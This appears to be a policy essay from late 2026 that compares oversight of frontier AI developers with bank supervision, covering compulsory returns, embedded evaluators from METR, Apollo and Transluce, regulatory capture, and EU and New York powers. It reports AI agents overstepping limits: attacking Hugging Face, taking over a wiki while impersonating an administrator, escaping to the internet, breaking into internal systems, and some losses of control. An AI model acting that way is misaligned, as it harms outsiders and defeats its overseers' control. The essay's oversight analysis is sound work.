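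### Regular returns on unreleased models

Banks report their loans and capital in returns, which are standard forms due on fixed dates. A developer's return would cover every model above a certain size, whether or not the company sells it. It could list when training began, how the model scored on agreed tests, what the company's own staff and agents use it for, and which safety tests were unfinished when that use began. Unlike the British AI survey, the return would be compulsory, and most answers would be dates and numbers that somebody could check later.

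California comes closest to supervising frontier developers. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They are confidential, and failing to send one can bring the same penalty as failing to report an incident.

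This is the only one of California's reporting duties that routinely covers models nobody outside the company has used. But the law sets no standard questions, so the office may find it hard to compare developers' summaries. The office also receives only a summary of what each developer concluded about itself.

A summary can leave out important information. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". An outside evaluator also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The evaluator calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Nothing in the public version was false, but a reader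 would have assumed the figure was well below two. A return that required the estimate, its range and the calculation behind it would have prevented this.

Returns would also need to be frequent. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows 56% between quarterly returns and 16% between monthly ones. Monthly figures seem reasonable, with an immediate notice whenever a model passes an agreed danger test for the first time. The EU already has a similar rule for model size, under which a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the computing threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

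Developers will object that such returns contain trade secrets, and some of the information is plainly valuable to competitors. But banks give their supervisors equally sensitive figures in confidence, so the objection is mainly a reason for the authority to keep the returns secret and secure. If it held every developer's returns, the authority would be an obvious target for spies. It could reduce the damage from a theft by asking for test results but not training methods.

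### One question put to several developers

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has already carried out something close to a thematic review. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out before answering. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one. It designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than tied to product launches, which suits risks that can arise before a launch.

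The companies took part voluntarily and approved which non-public information METR could disclose, whereas ASIC sent its 23 firms compulsory notices and decided itself what to publish. Under METR's method, a developer that dislikes the questions can decline to take part, and one that does take part can keep its worst figure private.

Even if a model can't fool its monitors, it can still cause harm if nobody responds to the signs. In a June progress report, METR (2026) judged that disabling or fooling monitors would be very hard for current models. The next month, OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had attacked it.

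A public authority could do better by asking every developer the same question, such as what evidence convinced it that its strongest model was safe to use internally. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because the models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Without the same evidence from other developers, nobody can tell whether a survey of 16 people was unusually thin or better than what the others had done.

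Anonymity would be pointless in such a review because, with only four developers, readers could guess which was which. The authority would do better to name the developers and agree beforehand on narrow categories of information to leave out.

### Near misses and lawful dangers

The harm thresholds in California's SB 53 largely exclude the incidents that an AI supervisor most needs to hear about. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks together. They posed as an administrator by registering an almost identical name that contained one Cyrillic letter. Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did. The agents hurt nobody, so the incident would not have met those thresholds.

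A better rule would require developers to report any event in which a model gets past a control that the developer's safety argument relied on, or acts against an outsider without permission. That would include the wiki incident, the attack on Hugging Face, the September escape to the live internet and the break-ins on OpenAI's internal systems. The second condition would also cover Mythos 5's attack during the British test, but only if the rule applied to testers as well as developers.

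Such a rule could produce many reports, given that OpenAI alone is said to have admitted more than 80 losses of control. Developers could list minor cases in their monthly return and report within a few days any case in which a model affected an outsider or an automatic shutdown failed. New York's RAISE Act, which applies to frontier developers from January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

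Whistleblower law similarly needs to cover serious dangers that break no law and would cause fewer than 50 casualties. The federal bill now stuck in committee would provide much of this protection for employees and contractors. It would make sense to protect outside evaluators too, since they may soon see more of a developer's internal evidence than most of its staff do. Whoever receives a warning must also be able to act on it, and an authority with the power to examine developers could investigate.

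### METR's staff at Anthropic

Developers have begun to let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving evaluators this access and called on its competitors to do the same. Several companies had also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent outside evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team such access.

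Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and the company encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Сизов (2026) adds in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's reports. It may require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

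The first major result was much more heavily redacted than these terms suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had begun the work in August, two months before the announcement, so older terms may have applied. The next assessment will be a better test of how narrow the categories are.

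METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Their estimate from one index of test scores was 1.9 times, but it fell to 1.4 when they included models from all developers.

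METR could examine the data itself and choose how to analyse it, which is close to the best of the four grades of evidence. The public version leaves out most of the key evidence, so readers have to trust METR's judgement, although METR told them how much was missing. An authority that received the full version could check the reasoning without exposing anything to Anthropic's competitors.

The access did lead to open disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is useful to a supervisor because it concerns a limit the firm set for itself. But the disagreement was fairly comfortable, since both sides thought the danger was small. Nobody yet knows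 whether Anthropic would accept a finding that it should stop training a model, or whether METR would be as frank if it expected to lose its access.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's Sam Altman answered Amodei's pledge on 12 September by promising employee-level access as well. OpenAI named METR and the research organisations Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. The programme appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

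Each assessor will study something different. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert controls during training, testing and internal use. METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the fourth arrangement, in which Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. This may be useful, but it is not oversight, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work.

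Transluce has published the fullest terms. Its staff will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception during a six-week pilot that starts in early December. They can use a handful of models, at least one internal, and read test transcripts and safety documents. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides on every request for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and the two intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

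The publishing restrictions matter most for frontier capability risk. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, so the public will hear nothing about these models, which no other channel reaches. An unredacted version of the results goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is not a public authority.

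Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from interviewing employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it separately. This condition protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it also gives OpenAI control over the most useful kind of inside information. If an engineer tells Apollo that the team skipped a test, OpenAI can decline to confirm it. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined, so readers learn that something is missing but not what it is.

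OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay is sensible when a report describes a security hole that attackers could use. A public authority could receive the finding on the first day and make sure the delay ended.

### Guests and examiners

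Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the way supervisors station resident examiners at the largest banks. The table compares the two best-documented arrangements with US practice.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Resident bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays them | METR's donors, with free model use from developers | Transluce, with OpenAI covering computing costs | The supervisor, often from fees on banks |
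| Who decides what they see | Anthropic, by giving access similar to its own risk team's | OpenAI, request by request | The supervisor, under the law |
| What the public learns | Published reports with redactions | A report with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Almost nothing about a particular bank |
| Who can end the work | Anthropic, since no law requires it | OpenAI has agreed to six weeks, and no law requires more | The supervisor or the legislature |
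| Which authority receives the full findings | None known | None known | The supervisor |
| Who can order a change | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | The supervisor |

Embedded evaluators have one advantage over American bank examiners, which is that they publish their findings, while examiners' findings are generally confidential. But examiners can stay when the bank wants them to leave, and can require the bank to fix the problems they find.

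Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison with banking is so misleading that it could undermine real regulation. Gyges points out that METR has only about 35 employees, relies on free tokens worth a great deal of money, and can stay only as long as Anthropic wants it there. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from some of those companies.

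The complaint about money seems the weakest of these. METR accepts neither funding from AI companies nor donations from frontier developers' employees. Its funding comes mainly from donations, including some from the UK's AI Security Institute. An evaluator also has to run the developer's models, and paying for the tokens would send donors' money to the company. Losing access would harm METR far more than losing free tokens. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, but an organisation that assesses unreleased models inevitably depends on the few companies that have them.

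Bank examiners are spread more thinly than six evaluators at a company with thousands of employees. In May 2012 The New York Times reported that about 110 American examiners worked inside JPMorgan, which then had roughly 260,000 employees. That is about one examiner for every 2,400 employees, a ratio six evaluators would match at a company of about 14,000. The comparison makes METR's coverage look better than it is, because AI agents, which no headcount includes, now do much of a frontier developer's work.

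The JPMorgan figure is more useful as a warning, because none of the 110 examiners sat in the offices of the investment unit whose trades lost the bank more than $6 billion that year. A permanent presence doesn't help much if nobody is examining the right part of the firm, and a developer that decides what evaluators see could keep them away from that part without lying to them.

### Capture among bank examiners

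Examiners who spend years inside a bank may come to share its point of view, a problem economists call capture. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred to banks and depended on their goodwill for information. One interviewee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks.

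Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations before the Fed fired her in 2012. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published extracts in 2014 in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. Segarra said she was fired for refusing to soften a finding about conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. The recordings are good evidence that one team had a timid culture, but they cannot show how common that culture was.

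State and federal supervisors take turns examining some American banks on a fixed schedule, which allows a more systematic test. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues compared the ratings that the two gave to the same banks and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. States with more lenient examiners also had higher rates of bank failure. The study found no sign that state examiners were seeking jobs at banks. The gap was related to how much weight state and federal supervisors gave to the local economy, and to some extent to their resources. Supervisors can therefore be lenient without being corrupt, simply because they care about the same things as the firms.

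METR's ties to Anthropic might work the same way. Evaluators who share the developers' worries about dangerous AI are likely to understand the evidence better, but they may also share the developers' assumptions. American banking suggests a cheap remedy, in which two teams with different employers take turns and then compare their findings. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could compare the two companies, but nobody would be comparing METR's findings with another evaluator's. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address assessors becoming employees but not the slower effect of sharing an office.

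Close supervision still appears to work on the whole. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which receive more of examiners' time, with similar banks in other districts. The more closely supervised banks had less risky loans, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. The risk of capture is a good reason to design examinations carefully but a weak reason to abandon them.

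Examiners can also see a problem and fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not moved quickly or forcefully enough. METR has no power to act on what it finds, so even a perfectly independent evaluator like it would need the backing of an authority willing to use its powers.

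### Public powers in Brussels and New York

The EU AI Office has had powers to supervise providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a model's provider. If these don't show whether the provider complies, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through a technical interface, and to the source code. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market.

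A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. No fine or compulsory evaluation is publicly known after four months of enforcement, so the effect of these powers is still unclear.

The main limit on the office's powers is that they apply to models on the European market. A model that a company in San Francisco uses only for its own research may fall outside the Act, although the office might still learn of it through the two-week notice. The office also has no resident staff at developers, so it could be requesting documents about one model while the company is already using the next one to write its code.

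The office also relies on the same small group of experts as everyone else. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to help the office assess the risk of losing control of AI. The contract gives a public body knowledge it badly needs. But if METR advised the office to take action against Anthropic, it would be opposing a company whose permission it needs for its own research.

New York's RAISE Act will create an oversight office, reportedly within the state's Department of Financial Services. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so one authority could see both a bank that uses a frontier model and the company that built it. If bank examiners learned that several lenders depend on the same model, the new office could raise this with the developer. However, the Act relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports and does not require developers to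 admit examiners, so the office will have to show that it can get information beyond these documents.

### The Amodei proposal and "regulatory capture"

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants much of what is missing to become law. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, developers would also publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder, evaluators would be barred from having financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

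The assignment system may be the most valuable part. Pollution auditors in Gujarat became far more truthful under reforms that included random assignment and payment from a central fund. METR may be a good choice, but Anthropic chose it rather than having it assigned, and the present arrangement has no central payment.

Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier developers and let the government block risky training. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. With a legal duty in place, companies could no longer ask evaluators to leave. It would still matter who employs the evaluators, because those who answer to a public authority can bring it findings that the company would rather keep quiet.

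David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Unlike Beim, Sacks used the phrase to mean that big companies shape rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. This is a fair suspicion whenever an industry leader asks for regulation. If each developer had to pay for a team of 25 evaluators, at an invented cost of $500,000 each, the bill would be $12.5 million a year. That is about 0.06% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, but 2.5% for one with $500 million, the point at which SB 53's stricter duties begin.

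A levy proportional to revenue would remove most of that disadvantage, and the authority could send smaller teams to smaller companies. The accusation of burdening rivals is stronger against rules about who may train large models at all, since established developers could help write a test that newcomers find hard to pass. It is weaker against inspection, because a company that wanted only to burden its rivals would not need to let outsiders read its own internal reports.

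The drafts that companies write deserve close reading. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, analysed a proposal that OpenAI had published eight days before Anthropic's. It found that OpenAI had specified pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws, in much more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions that the rest of the proposal depends on. If legislators enacted pre-emption first, developers would be free of state laws such as SB 53 before anyone could inspect those developers.

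### Whether banking is the right model

Academic arguments for supervision start from what outsiders cannot know. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, so governments need to see into development and have supervisory authorities with enforcement powers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss faults they could find by studying its inner workings, its training data or the company's own test results. Both arguments favour having a supervisor inside the company over relying on forms it sends in.

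Guha, Lawrence and colleagues were more sceptical in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023). They found that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing each require technical standards or institutional abilities that governments often lack. For example, there is no agreed level at which a model becomes too dangerous to train, so the first examiners would have to rely heavily on judgement, which makes regulatory capture easier.

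*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a way around governments' lack of expertise. Governments would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Private regulators could attract experts whom a public salary would not. But they would be in the same position as the Gujarat auditors unless the government assigned them to developers or checked their work closely. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so the company's interest in private evaluators is older than its agreement with METR.

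Banks also receive benefits in return for being supervised. They can borrow from the central bank, and governments insure their deposits, so taxpayers have a direct reason to want banks examined. Developers receive no equivalent guarantee, but the case for supervising them doesn't depend on one. Governments inspect nuclear plants and aircraft factories because an accident would hurt people who never agreed to the risk, and a model that was stolen or escaped its developer's control could also hurt such people.

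Giving more people access to an unreleased model increases the risk of theft, because a thief could deceive or bribe any of them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive but treated both cases as near misses. To limit leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codenames known only to the researchers directly involved. Examiners who work on the developer's premises and equipment, as Transluce's staff will, don't need to take a copy of the model away. That is safer than sending models to an authority's own laboratory, but it lets the company see what the examiners are doing.

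Finding enough people would be harder than finding the money. Teams of 25 at four developers would cost $50 million a year at the invented rate above, which a levy could easily raise, but the 100 people needed are almost three times METR's entire staff. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Shared tools would help, and METR has released its software for running tests on a large scale, which at least one government unit can use. A public authority could begin with five or six specialists at each developer, drawn partly from the AI Security Institute and similar bodies, and give them the legal right to stay.
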